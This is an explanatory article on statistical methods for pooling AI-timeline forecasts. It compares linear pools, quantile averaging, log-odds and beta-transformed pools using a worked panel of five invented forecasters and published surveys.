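# How methods of pooling forecasts change the late tail of AI timelines

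## Timeline forecasts as distributions, and what it means to pool them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of ability, such as doing nearly all office work as well as a skilled professional. Nobody can name the year with confidence, so careful forecasters spread their probability over many possible dates and often assign some to "never". Surveys, forecasting websites and research groups collect these forecasts and usually publish a single curve or headline year. They produce it by pooling the individual forecasts with a formula, and several formulas are in common use.

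The choice of pooling formula matters most for late dates. For example, five forecasters might give median estimates for the milestone of 4, 7, 10, 18 and 70 years from the start of 2027. Averaging their probabilities that it arrives after 2050 gives about 28%. Averaging their log-odds, a rescaled form of probability, gives 17%, and using the middle forecaster's probability gives 14%. Extremizing, which moves the log-odds average further from 50%, gives about 8% at a moderate setting. The highest result is more than three times the lowest, even though the individual forecasts are the same.

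*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of pooling to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the truth. Galton later recommended the median instead, so the debate over means and medians is nearly as old as pooling itself. Each of those guesses was a single number, but an AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution, and there is more than one way to average distributions.

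### What a timeline distribution contains

A timeline forecast can be written as F(t), the cumulative probability that the milestone has arrived by date t. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) on average a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and 50% by 2033, so F(2029) = 0.25 and F(2033) = 0.50.

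The survival probability S(t) = 1 − F(t) is the probability that the milestone has not arrived by t. For the same forecasters, S(2029) is 75%. The name comes from medical statistics, where the event is often a death, but the mathematics applies to the time until any event. Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, use it to pool forecasts of the first hard freeze of the Nordic autumn.

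The density is the rate at which probability accumulates, or the slope of F. In the Metaculus forecast, F rises by 25 percentage points between 2029 and 2033, so the average density over those years is a little over 6 points a year.

A quantile turns the question round: fix a probability and ask for the date at which F reaches it. The 50% quantile is the median, 2033 in the Metaculus case. Quantiles need some care when a forecast comes with a condition attached, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) illustrates. The Institute asked its expert panel, in April and May 2026, whether most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so when. The median expert gave 80% to the first question. On the condition that it happens, the 25%, 50% and 75% dates were 2039, 2050 and 2065. It is tempting to read this as an even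 chance by 2050. Multiplying the two answers gives 0.8 × 0.5, or about 40% by 2050, hence S(2050) of about 60%, and the unconditional median falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (Even that is rough, since the two medians need not belong to the same expert.)

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% chance of no AGI by 2100 corresponds to odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here −1.39. An 80% chance has log-odds of +1.39, and an even chance has log-odds of zero. The same change in probability produces a larger change in log-odds near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from a 1% to a 0.1% chance of late AGI lowers the probability by only 0.9 percentage points, but it takes the log-odds from −4.6 to −6.9, a slightly larger change than going from 50% to 90%. One of the main ways pooling rules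 differ is in how much weight they give to a difference like this.

### Averaging down the page or across it

Two forecasters' cumulative curves, plotted with dates on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, can be pooled vertically or horizontally. Vertical pooling combines the probabilities that the curves give for the same date. Horizontal pooling combines the dates at which the curves reach the same probability. Repeating either procedure along the whole axis produces a complete pooled curve, and the two results can look quite different.

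Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, illustrate this with two normal forecasts of equal width whose centres lie three standard deviations apart. In AI dates, one forecaster might centre on 2044 and the other on 2056, each with a standard deviation of 4 years. The first forecaster gives a 0.6% chance of arrival after 2054 and the second gives 69%, so the vertical average is 35%. Horizontal averaging takes the mean of the two dates at each quantile, which puts the combined median at 2050. Since the two curves have the same shape, the result keeps that shape, with a standard deviation of 4 years and a 16% chance of arrival after 2054.

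The vertical average has two humps, one for each forecaster. The horizontal average has a single hump on 2050, a year that neither forecaster thought especially likely. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) showed that the two averages always have the same mean date and that averaging quantiles gives the lower variance. Here the standard deviations are 4 years for the horizontal average and about 7 for the vertical one.

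Averaging log-odds and extremizing are both vertical methods because they start from probabilities at one date. The median is a special case because, according to *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013), taking the middle probability at each date gives the same result, under certain conditions, as taking the middle date at each probability.

### The trouble with "never"

A forecaster who gives 10% to "never" has a cumulative curve that climbs to 90% and then runs flat forever. Medical statisticians know this shape well from treatments that cure some patients outright. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write it as

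S(t) = (1 − p) + p · S_u(t)

where 1 − p is the share of patients who will never have the event and S_u(t) is the survival curve of everyone else. For AI timelines, 1 − p is the forecaster's probability of "never". S(t) falls towards that share and stops there.

The mean waiting time is the sum of every possible wait multiplied by its probability. If a forecaster puts 10% on "never", the mean is infinite, however soon the other 90% comes. Vila, Nakano and Dorea (2026), in *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals*, treat such a forecast as an improper distribution, in which the probabilities of all the finite dates add up to less than one. One such forecaster among a hundred makes the panel's average date infinite. Horizontal averaging has the same problem at individual quantiles, because a forecaster with 10% on "never" has no 95% date to contribute. Taylor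 and Meng exclude curves with flat stretches from horizontal combining for a related reason, which is that a flat stretch matches one probability to many dates. Vertical pooling avoids the problem because every forecaster has a probability for a given date, such as 2050, even if they also put some probability on "never".

Survey researchers have tended to exclude "never" answers. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013 when machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never", which 1.2%, 4.1% and 16.5% did for the three dates. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages, but the mean answer for the 50% date was still 2081, 41 years later than the median of 2040. The mean can be this much later because respondents could choose years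 thousands of years ahead but none in the past. With about 163 dated answers, changing one from 2040 to 5000 would make the mean some 18 years later.

The average date is distorted even more when answers have no upper limit. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the raw answers from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. For the number of years until machines have a 50% chance of being able to do every human occupation, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000. Leaving out answers of "never" therefore doesn't fix the average date, because a few enormous finite answers distort it almost as much.

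### Five invented forecasters

Forecasters disagree enough that the choice of pooling rule matters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That is more than two decades earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast. Some of the gap comes from the questions, since the Institute capped the system's running cost and asked when a majority of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The Institute's survey was also half a year older. No pooling rule can correct for a difference in questions, because all of them assume that everyone is forecasting the same event.

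An invented panel of five forecasters, A to E, avoids the problem. They all forecast the same milestone, and each one's waiting time from 1 January 2027 follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. This distribution suits timelines because a wait cannot be negative and errors tend to be proportional. A commenter on *update to samotsvety agi timelines*, a post about the Samotsvety forecasting group's AGI forecasts, supposes, for example, that a forecaster is as likely to be wrong by double the number of years as by half.

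Two parameters determine each curve, the median wait m and the spread σ, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait. Forecasters A to D have σ = 0.8, so one standard deviation is a factor of about 2.2. Forecaster C, with a median of 10 years, therefore puts roughly two thirds of the probability between 4.5 and 22 years. Forecaster E expects a much longer wait and is less certain, with σ = 1.2, and puts the same share between 21 and 232 years.

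The survival probability follows from the lognormal formula that Cunen and colleagues also use:

S(t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − ln m) / σ)

Here t is the number of years from the start of 2027, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. At the end of 2050, t is 24, so for C, z = (ln 24 − ln 10) / 0.8 = (3.178 − 2.303) / 0.8 = 1.094. Since Φ(1.094) is 0.863, S(2050) is 0.137, or 13.7%. At the end of 2100, t is 74, and the same steps give C a survival probability of 0.6%.

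| Forecaster | Median wait (years) | Median date | σ | S(2050) | S(2100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | start of 2031 | 0.8 | 1.3% | 0.01% |
| B | 7 | start of 2034 | 0.8 | 6.2% | 0.16% |
| C | 10 | start of 2037 | 0.8 | 13.7% | 0.6% |
| D | 18 | start of 2045 | 0.8 | 36.0% | 3.9% |
| E | 70 | start of 2097 | 1.2 | 81.4% | 48.2% |

How far apart these people are depends on the scale. In percentage points, A and B are only 5 points apart on 2050, while D and E are 45 points apart. In odds, the two gaps look fairly similar, since B's figure is about 5 times A's and E's is about 8 times D's. A rule that works on probabilities therefore responds mostly to E's distance from the rest, while one that works on log-odds also responds to how confident A is.

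For simplicity, nobody on the panel gives any weight to "never", so that every pooling rule can use the same five curves. This makes the late tail smaller. If C gave "never" a 10% probability and kept the same curve for the other 90%, C's S(2050) would rise from 13.7% to 22.3%, and S(2100) from 0.6% to 10.6%.

### What "a fatter tail" can mean

When people say that one pooling rule gives a fatter tail than another, they can mean different things. They may mean that it puts more probability after a fixed date, which S(2050) measures for 2050. They may also mean that it gives a wider distribution, with a larger variance or a longer gap between its early and late quantiles. Statisticians who call a distribution heavy-tailed usually mean that S(t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve at very distant dates.

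Changing the pooling rule can raise one of these and lower another. For the two forecasters centred on 2044 and 2056, switching from the vertical to the horizontal average narrows the pool and cuts the probability of arrival after 2054 from 35% to 16%, but it raises the probability of arrival after 2046 from 65% to 84%. A rule that gives a narrower distribution can therefore raise or lower S(2050), depending on where 2050 falls among the forecasts.

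Slow decay is an even worse guide to how much probability a forecast puts on late dates. Every lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed in the statistical sense, including A's, which puts only 1.3% on the years after 2050. Another forecaster might give the milestone a steady 1% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived. That curve decays exponentially, so it is not heavy-tailed, yet its S(2050) is 79%. A's curve eventually rises above it, but only after about four thousand years, when both probabilities are far below one in a trillion. For a question about this century, the relevant quantity is the probability past a named date, and a pooling rule that raises it at 2100 may still lower it at 2040.

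## The linear pool: averaging the probabilities

The linear pool takes the probabilities that forecasters give for a date and averages them. If each forecaster has a weight w, and the weights are positive and add up to one, the pooled survival curve is

S_pool(t) = w₁·S₁(t) + w₂·S₂(t) + … + wₙ·Sₙ(t)

The linear pool averages the forecasters' probabilities that the milestone has arrived by each date. Averaging their densities gives the same distribution. The linear pool is the most popular way to combine whole distributions. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia uses it for its Survey of Professional Forecasters (Knüppel and Krüger, 2021, *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*). The organisers of the 2023 survey of AI researchers used it for their headline curve.

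In the worked panel, each forecaster has a weight of one fifth, so S(2050) is (1.3 + 6.2 + 13.7 + 36.0 + 81.4) / 5, or 27.7%. The same calculation gives 10.6% for 2100. Forecaster E accounts for 59% of the 2050 figure and 91% of the 2100 figure.

| | All five | Without E |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | early 2038 | mid-2035 |
| 90% date | 2105 | 2056 |
| S(2050) | 27.7% | 14.3% |
| S(2100) | 10.6% | 1.2% |

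Including E moves the linear pool's median by less than three years but its 90% date by about half a century, so someone who reads only the median would miss most of E's effect.

A forecaster's weight limits their influence on the pool at any date. If E became almost certain of late arrival and raised their S(2050) from 81.4% to 99.9%, the pool would rise by only 3.7 points. If A lowered theirs from 1.3% to one in a million, a huge change in odds, the pool would fall by a quarter of a point. The combined weight of the late forecasters matters more. If E's weight were cut to 10% and the others shared the rest equally, the pool's S(2050) would be 21.0% and its S(2100) 5.9%.

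### Why the late tail survives

Every term in the pooling formula is zero or more, so the sum can't be smaller than any one of its terms:

S_pool(t) ≥ wᵢ·Sᵢ(t) for every forecaster i

E's term alone therefore makes the panel's S(2050) at least 0.2 × 81.4%, or 16.3%, however early the other four expect the milestone. For 2100 the minimum is 9.6%, and the pooled probability is only one percentage point higher.

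At more distant dates, the other forecasters' terms shrink to almost nothing and the pool approaches the floor. By the end of 2200, E accounts for about 99% of the pool's remaining probability. In general, a linear pool eventually decays at the rate of its slowest-decaying member. The weight scales that member's tail down by the same factor at every date, so it never makes the tail fall faster.

Probability on "never" is the extreme case because it doesn't decay at all. If C put 10% on "never", as in the earlier variation on the panel, the pooled curve would level off at 2%, and S(2100) would rise from 10.6% to 12.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert left a 20% chance of no agreed AGI by 2100. One such forecaster in a group of five would keep the pool's S(2100) for that milestone at 4% or more, even if the other four were certain of AGI by 2035.

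### The falling arrival rate

A linear pool can also have a shape that none of its members has. The easiest way to see this is through the arrival rate, which is the chance per year that the milestone arrives, given that it hasn't arrived yet. Suppose one forecaster expects a constant rate of 10% a year and another a constant rate of 1%. Their survival curves are e^(−0.10t) and e^(−0.01t), and neither of them thinks the milestone becomes any more or less likely as the years go by. The pool with equal weights looks like this:

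| Years from start | 10% forecaster's S | 1% forecaster's S | Pool's S | Pool's arrival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 90.5% | 63.6% | 3.6% |
| 24 | 9.1% | 78.7% | 43.9% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 60.7% | 30.7% | 1.1% |

The rate falls because of the way the pool mixes the two. Dividing the pooled density by the pooled survival probability gives

h_pool(t) = (w₁·S₁(t)·h₁ + w₂·S₂(t)·h₂) / (w₁·S₁(t) + w₂·S₂(t))

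where h₁ and h₂ are the two forecasters' rates. This is an average of the rates, but each forecaster's weight is multiplied by the survival probability that they gave. At the start both probabilities are 100% and the average is 5.5%. After 24 years without the milestone, the slow forecaster has 90% of the effective weight, because that forecaster gave a much higher chance to so long a wait.

After 24 years, the linear pool gives a survival probability of 44%, whereas averaging the two rates and holding the result at 5.5% gives 27%. The 17-point difference comes from the shifting weights, which match those Bayes' theorem would give to two rival hypotheses. The linear pool therefore makes most sense to someone who thinks one of the two forecasters is right.

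Cunen and colleagues use a formula of the same form, which they call hazard blending, for their freeze dates. For each day, they divide the weighted number of weather simulations that freeze on that day by the weighted number that had not yet frozen. If the sets of simulations were equally large and every simulation ran until the freeze, the result would match the linear pool exactly.

The worked panel shows the same decline, although its members' own rates also change. Its pooled arrival rate peaks at about 7.7% a year in 2031, then falls to 3.5% by the end of 2050 and 1.2% by the end of 2100. Much of the fall occurs because E's forecast looks much more credible than A's if the milestone still hasn't arrived by 2050, so the fall is not a prediction by the panel that AI progress will slow down.

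### Uncertainty and disagreement

A linear pool is wide for two reasons. Each forecaster is unsure, and the forecasters differ from one another. The variance of the pool separates neatly into the two parts:

pool's variance = average of the forecasters' variances + variance of the forecasters' means

Knüppel and Krüger call the second term disagreement. For the worked panel, the split is easiest to calculate on the logarithm of the wait, where each forecaster's curve is a normal distribution with variance σ². The average variance is (4 × 0.64 + 1.44) / 5 = 0.80. The five means are the logarithms of 4, 7, 10, 18 and 70, and their variance is 0.96. Disagreement therefore makes up 54% of the total variance. Without E, its share would be 32%.

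Disagreement's share of the panel's variance depends heavily on the scale. In plain years it is only 17%, because E's own uncertainty stretches over centuries and far outweighs everything else. Both figures are correct, so anyone who quotes a disagreement share for a timeline panel should state the scale.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is the first paper on the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of 339 experts. It reports that, across all the questions on which the experts could give a range, disagreement among them accounted for 51% of the variation and individual uncertainty for 49%. These questions asked for quantities in given years, such as the share of American ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide in 2030, so the closeness to the worked panel's 54% is a coincidence.

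Murphy and colleagues used a linear pool, but they first had to construct a curve for each expert. The experts gave only three values, which they thought the outcome had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Murphy and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to these by least squares, using a beta distribution for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit. They then averaged the curves, weighted so that four groups (computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists) each counted for a quarter, and drew random samples from the result to find its quantiles. They used the variance formula above to calculate the split.

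On self-driving cars, the median expert's middle range ran from 8% to 35% of trips. The middle half of the pooled distribution was wider, from 6.9% to 46.1%, and disagreement among experts made up 47% of its variance. Members of the public disagreed more, and their disagreement made up 66% of the variance on the same question.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that this method has a weakness for late tails. Half of each expert's probability lies outside the expert's lowest and highest answers, and the fitted curve determines how that half is spread. The Institute's later question about AGI dates has the same gap, because the type of curve the analyst picked would determine how the last quarter of the median expert's conditional forecast is spread over the years from 2065 to 2100. A linear pool averages these guesses directly, and they make up most of its late tail.

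Disagreement also has a benefit. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) studies a family of accuracy measures that includes the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). On every measure in the family, the linear pool beats its members' average score by exactly the amount of their disagreement. On the question of arrival after 2050, the worked panel's gain is 0.086 whether or not the milestone arrives by then. If it does, the members' average Brier score will be 0.163 and the pool's 0.077, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.609 and 0.523.

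Krüger also proves that, for scores in this family, the linear pool is the combination closest on average to the individual forecasts, which supports using it to represent a group's opinion. But the logarithmic pool is the closest under the logarithmic score, which lies outside the family.

### Calibrated forecasters, underconfident pool

Being the most central combination does not make the linear pool calibrated. In fact, if its members are calibrated, it can't be.

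One way to check a forecaster's calibration is to take many past questions and record the height of the forecaster's cumulative curve at the true answer. If the curve had reached 30% by the date the event happened, the record is 0.3. For a calibrated forecaster, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. If they bunch around 0.5, the true answers fell near the centre of the forecasts more often than they should have, so the forecasts were too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, call a forecast neutrally dispersed when the variance is 1/12 and overdispersed when it is smaller.

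Their theorem concerns a linear pool in which every forecaster has a positive weight and no two forecasters always give the same forecast. If each forecaster is neutrally dispersed and each one's records can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the pool is overdispersed. Calibrated forecasters always meet both of these conditions. Even when the conditions aren't met, the pool is still at least as dispersed as its least dispersed member.

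The proof begins with the pooled curve, which is the average of the individual curves. Its record on each question is therefore the average of the forecasters' records. An average of several numbers varies less than the most variable of them, unless they all move together perfectly. So if each forecaster's records have a variance of 1/12, the pool's must have less. Stephen Hora showed in 2004 that a mixture of two different calibrated densities cannot be calibrated, and the theorem adds that the mixture is always too wide.

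Gneiting and Ranjan also simulated three calibrated forecasters, each with some shared and some private information. On 500 test cases, the variances of the individual records were 0.081, 0.086 and 0.085, all close to the ideal. The variance of the linear pool's record was only 0.066. The pool still had a better average logarithmic score than any of the three forecasters, so a pool can be too wide and still be the best forecast available.

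Knüppel and Krüger work out how large the excess is. They assume that each forecaster is variance-unbiased, meaning that the variance they state equals, on average, the squared error of their mean. They then use an identity that holds on every question:

average squared error of the forecasters = squared error of the pooled mean + disagreement

The pooled mean is therefore more accurate than the typical forecaster by the amount of the disagreement. The linear pool's variance should be smaller than the typical forecaster's by the same amount, but it is larger by that amount, so on average it is too large by twice the expected disagreement.

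To put numbers into their own example, suppose two people have to predict the sum of three independent random quantities, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first person sees only the first quantity, and the second person sees only the second. Each correctly states the quantity they saw as their mean and gives a variance of 2 for the two they didn't see. The average of their means has an expected squared error of 1.5. Their expected disagreement, measured as the variance between their means, is 0.5. The linear pool adds this to the variance of 2 that each person gave, so its variance is 2.5 on average. That is too large by 1, which is twice the expected disagreement.

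This suggests removing the disagreement. Knüppel and Krüger propose a centred linear pool, which shifts every forecaster's curve to the pooled mean before averaging. It outperformed the ordinary linear pool in their simulations and on inflation forecasts. Applied to the worked panel on the logarithmic scale, it gives an S(2050) of 23.5% and an S(2100) of 2.6%. The linear pool's S(2100) is 10.6%, about four times as high, so most of the panel's probability beyond 2100 comes from the distance between E and the others. If the forecasters are variance-unbiased, even the centred pool is too wide, because the linear pool overstates the variance by twice the disagreement and centring removes only half of that excess.

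### Forecasters who are too narrow

All of this depends on the individual forecasts being about as wide as they should be, and many aren't. Gneiting and Ranjan think the linear pool has done well in practice partly because the forecasts it combines are so often too narrow. Knüppel and Krüger accept that the extra variance can be welcome when the individual variances are too small.

The identity for squared errors can reveal overconfidence before the question resolves. Because the squared error of the average forecast can't be negative, the forecasters' average squared error must be at least as large as their disagreement. On the worked panel, disagreement is 0.96 on the logarithmic scale and the average stated variance is 0.80. So whatever year the milestone arrives, the average squared error of A to E will be larger than the average variance they stated. Forecasters who are well calibrated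 over a career can still make larger errors than they expected on a single question.

The same pattern is harder to excuse across many questions. For the experts in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the two shares were 51% and 49%. If those figures are typical of each question, the experts could be variance-unbiased only if their pooled mean were almost exactly right every time, which nobody expects. For the public, the shares were 63% and 37%. The average participant's ranges are therefore probably too narrow, though the fitted curves leave some doubt.

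By the same algebra, the linear pool has the right width only if the individual forecasts are so narrow that their average squared error exceeds their average stated variance by twice the disagreement. On the worked panel, the average squared error would have to be 0.80 + 1.91 = 2.71, or about 3.4 times the stated variance. In standard deviations, the forecasters' typical errors would have to be about 1.8 times as large as they expect. The expert panel's shares give nearly the same factor. Errors of that size are quite believable for a question this hard, but they are much larger than the minimum that disagreement alone implies.

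Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes. The errors of single-number forecasts appeared to be very fat-tailed, meaning that a few were enormous. This supports using wide distributions, but it also makes calculations with variances less dependable, because a few extreme errors can dominate the average.

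Extra width helps only if it puts probability where the outcomes fall, and recent AI forecasts have mostly erred in one direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest out. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. When forecasters share an error like this, the spread of their forecasts doesn't reflect it. A linear pool might then have the right width but be centred too late, in which case the probability that E adds after 2050 makes the forecast worse. Todd's comparison covers short-term capabilities, so it provides little direct evidence about what happens after 2050, but it weakens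 the argument that a pool with a fat late tail must be the cautious choice.

### The beta-transformed pool

If the linear pool has the wrong width, one can correct it afterwards. The beta-transformed linear pool does this by passing the pooled cumulative curve through a second function:

F_beta(t) = B(F_pool(t); α, β)

B is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as its input does. The positive numbers α and β set its shape. When both equal 1, the probabilities don't change. When they are equal and above 1, probabilities move away from 50%, which narrows the forecast. Ranjan and Gneiting had introduced the method a year earlier, in *Combining probability forecasts*, for events that either happen or don't. Their 2011 paper extends it to whole distributions and proves that, for continuous forecasts that cover the same range as the outcome,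 some choice of α and β always gives neutral dispersion. No choice of weights can guarantee neutral dispersion for the plain linear pool.

In the simulation with three calibrated forecasters, the fitted values were α = 1.49 and β = 1.44. The variance of the records rose from 0.066 under the linear pool to 0.084, almost exactly what it should be, and the average logarithmic score improved again.

The effect on a late tail is large. The panel's results for three settings are:

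| α = β | S(2050) | S(2100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear pool) | 27.7% | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 22.6% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 3.1% |

When β is above 1, the transformation removes the floor under the tail. At distant dates, the transformed survival probability is roughly proportional to the linear pool's survival probability raised to the power β, so it shrinks faster than the slowest member's. The probability of "never" shrinks too. If C put 10% on "never", the linear pool would give "never" a 2% probability, and a transformation with both parameters at 1.5 would reduce that to about 0.5%.

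The choice of settings makes a large difference, and the theory offers no default. Gneiting and Ranjan choose the weights and both parameters by maximising the average logarithmic score on past cases with known outcomes, of which they had 500 in the simulation. Cunen and colleagues likewise estimate theirs from earlier pairs of forecasts and outcomes, which is practical for the first hard freeze because there is one every autumn. *Empirically transformed linear opinion pools* (2022) offers another repair, which reshapes the pool to match the past distribution of the quantity being forecast. It improved forecasts of US inflation by roughly 10% to 30% in an evaluation over 122 quarters.

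There are no past cases of human-level AI arriving, but one could fit the parameters on other questions that the same people have answered. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel will provide some as its forecasts for 2027 and 2030 resolve. We could then check whether the experts' ranges for the next few years were too narrow. But the late tail depends mainly on β, and we can estimate β from short-range questions only if we assume that people misjudge their uncertainty about the next three years in the same way as their uncertainty about the next fifty.

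## Averaging the dates, or taking the median

Averaging dates instead of probabilities also avoids the linear pool's extra width, and it needs no parameter estimated from past cases. For each probability u, take the date Qᵢ(u) at which forecaster i's cumulative curve reaches u, and average these dates:

Q_pool(u) = w₁·Q₁(u) + w₂·Q₂(u) + … + wₙ·Qₙ(u)

Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, trace the method of averaging dates to a biologist named Vincent, who published it in 1912, and some statisticians still call it Vincentization. Part of its appeal is that it needs only a few dates from each forecaster, such as those for 10%, 50% and 90%, which is all that many of them state. The linear pool needs a full probability curve from each person.

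The five median waits on the worked panel average (4 + 7 + 10 + 18 + 70) / 5 = 21.8 years. That puts the pooled median in October 2048, although four of the five forecasters have medians no later than the start of 2045.

### Same mean, smaller variance

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* proves that this pool has the same mean as the linear pool and a lower variance. The mean of any distribution is the average of Q(u) over all u. Q_pool is the average of the forecasters' dates at every u, so its mean is the average of their means, which is also the mean of the linear pool.

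For the variance, compare the average squared wait under each rule. At every u, the square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares:

(w₁·Q₁ + … + wₙ·Qₙ)² ≤ w₁·Q₁² + … + wₙ·Qₙ²

Averaged over all u, the left side is the mean squared wait of the date average, and the right side is that of the linear pool. The two pools have the same mean, so the date average, which has the smaller mean square, also has the smaller variance. The variances are equal only if all the forecasters have the same curve. Fakoor and colleagues state the result for every even power, not just the square, and warn that a sharper forecast is better only if it stays calibrated.

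In the worked panel, both pools have a mean wait of 39.5 years, but the standard deviation is 127 years for the linear pool and 61 years for the date average.

### A sharper forecast with more probability after 2050

It would be natural to expect the sharper pool to give late arrival a lower probability. On the worked panel it does the opposite. At a given u, forecasters A to D have dates of m·e^(0.8z) and E has 70·e^(1.2z), where z is the point on a standard bell curve with u below it. The average date is therefore

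Q_pool = 7.8·e^(0.8z) + 14·e^(1.2z)

because the medians of A to D add up to 39, and a fifth of that is 7.8. Setting the average equal to 24 years gives z = 0.091, which corresponds to a cumulative probability of 53.6%. So S(2050) is 46.4%, compared with 27.7% under the linear pool. The same steps for 74 years give an S(2100) of 12.8%, compared with 10.6%.

The shared mean explains most of this, because a mean wait of 39.5 years ends in mid-2066, well after 2050. The linear pool is wide because it combines a good chance of arrival in the next decade with a small chance of a wait lasting centuries. The date average has less of both. It gives an 8% probability of arrival by the end of 2031, compared with 24% for the linear pool, and much of the probability removed from the early years ends up after 2050.

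For waiting times, the mean also equals the area under the survival curve. Two pools with the same mean therefore have the same area, so a curve that is higher at first must be lower later. On the worked panel, the date average has a higher survival probability than the linear pool until about 2125 and a thinner tail after that. At the end of 2200, its survival probability is 2.8%, compared with 4.5% for the linear pool.

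Forecaster E causes nearly all of the increase. Without E, averaging the dates gives an S(2050) of 13.0%, slightly below the linear pool's 14.3%. E's mean wait is 144 years, and a fifth of that, which is E's share of the average, makes up 73% of the panel's mean wait.

The date average also has a floor, like the linear pool, but of a different kind. No wait can be negative, so the average date is never less than E's date multiplied by E's weight. With a weight of one fifth, this means that

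S_pool(t) ≥ S_E(5t)

Averaging dates divides E's waiting times by five, whereas the linear pool divides E's probabilities by five. E gives a 32.7% chance of waiting more than 120 years, which is five times the wait until 2050. The date average therefore gives at least a 32.7% chance that the milestone comes after 2050, however soon the other four expect it, compared with a minimum of 16.3% under the linear pool. For very distant dates, the linear pool has the higher minimum, because a wait five times as long eventually becomes less than a fifth as likely under E's curve.

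Fakoor and colleagues prove a related result for two forecasters, one with a heavier tail than the other. Averaging their probabilities preserves the heavier tail, up to a constant factor, while averaging their quantiles gives a thinner tail if the logarithm of the heavier density always curves downwards, as it does for a bell curve. Lognormal densities don't meet that condition. The worked panel's tail eventually becomes thinner, but only at dates too late to matter for a question about this century.

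Real survey answers show much the same pattern. Müller and Bostrom averaged the years that researchers gave in 2012 and 2013, and got 10%, 50% and 90% dates of 2036, 2081 and 2183. The medians of the same answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. If each set of dates is read as a timeline distribution, the averages put S(2050) above 50%, and the medians put it between 10% and 50%.

### Averaging the logarithms

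Someone who thinks of timelines in multiples, so that 5 years is as far from 10 as 50 is from 100, might instead average the logarithms of the waits at each probability, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the waits. Fakoor and colleagues explain that if all the forecasts belong to a family whose members differ only in location and scale, such as the normal distributions, their quantile average belongs to it too. The logarithms of the panel's waits all follow normal distributions, so the pool is another lognormal. Its σ is the average of the five forecasts' σs, 0.88, and its median is the fifth root of 4 × 7 × 10 × 18 × 70, or 12.9 years. For 2050, z = (3.178 − 2.555) / 0.88 = 0.708, and S(2050) is 23.9%.

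| | Linear pool | Average of years | Average of log-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | early 2038 | October 2048 | November 2039 |
| Arrival by end of 2031 | 24% | 8% | 14% |
| S(2050) | 27.7% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| S(2100) | 10.6% | 12.8% | 2.3% |
| S(2200) | 4.5% | 2.8% | 0.2% |

The variance theorem also holds here on the logarithmic scale. The log-year average has the same mean logarithm as the linear pool, but the variance of the logarithm is 0.77 instead of 1.76. This time the shared centre is in late 2039, so the narrower distribution puts less probability on the years after 2050. The two survival curves cross around the start of 2045.

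Switching from years to log-years therefore halves S(2050) and cuts S(2100) by more than four fifths, though the forecasts and the basic method are the same. The linear pool is the same on either scale, because each forecaster's probability of "not by the end of 2050" doesn't depend on whether time is measured in years or log-years. Quantile averaging in log-years also depends on the year from which the waits are counted. Counting from 2017 instead of 2027 would move the pooled median from late 2039 to mid-2042. If the waits are always counted from the present, which seems the obvious choice, the pool can shift as time passes even if nobody changes their forecast.

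### Variance shrinkage

The main objection to quantile averaging comes from Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*. It rests on a chain of inequalities that puts the forecasters' average variance between those of the two pools:

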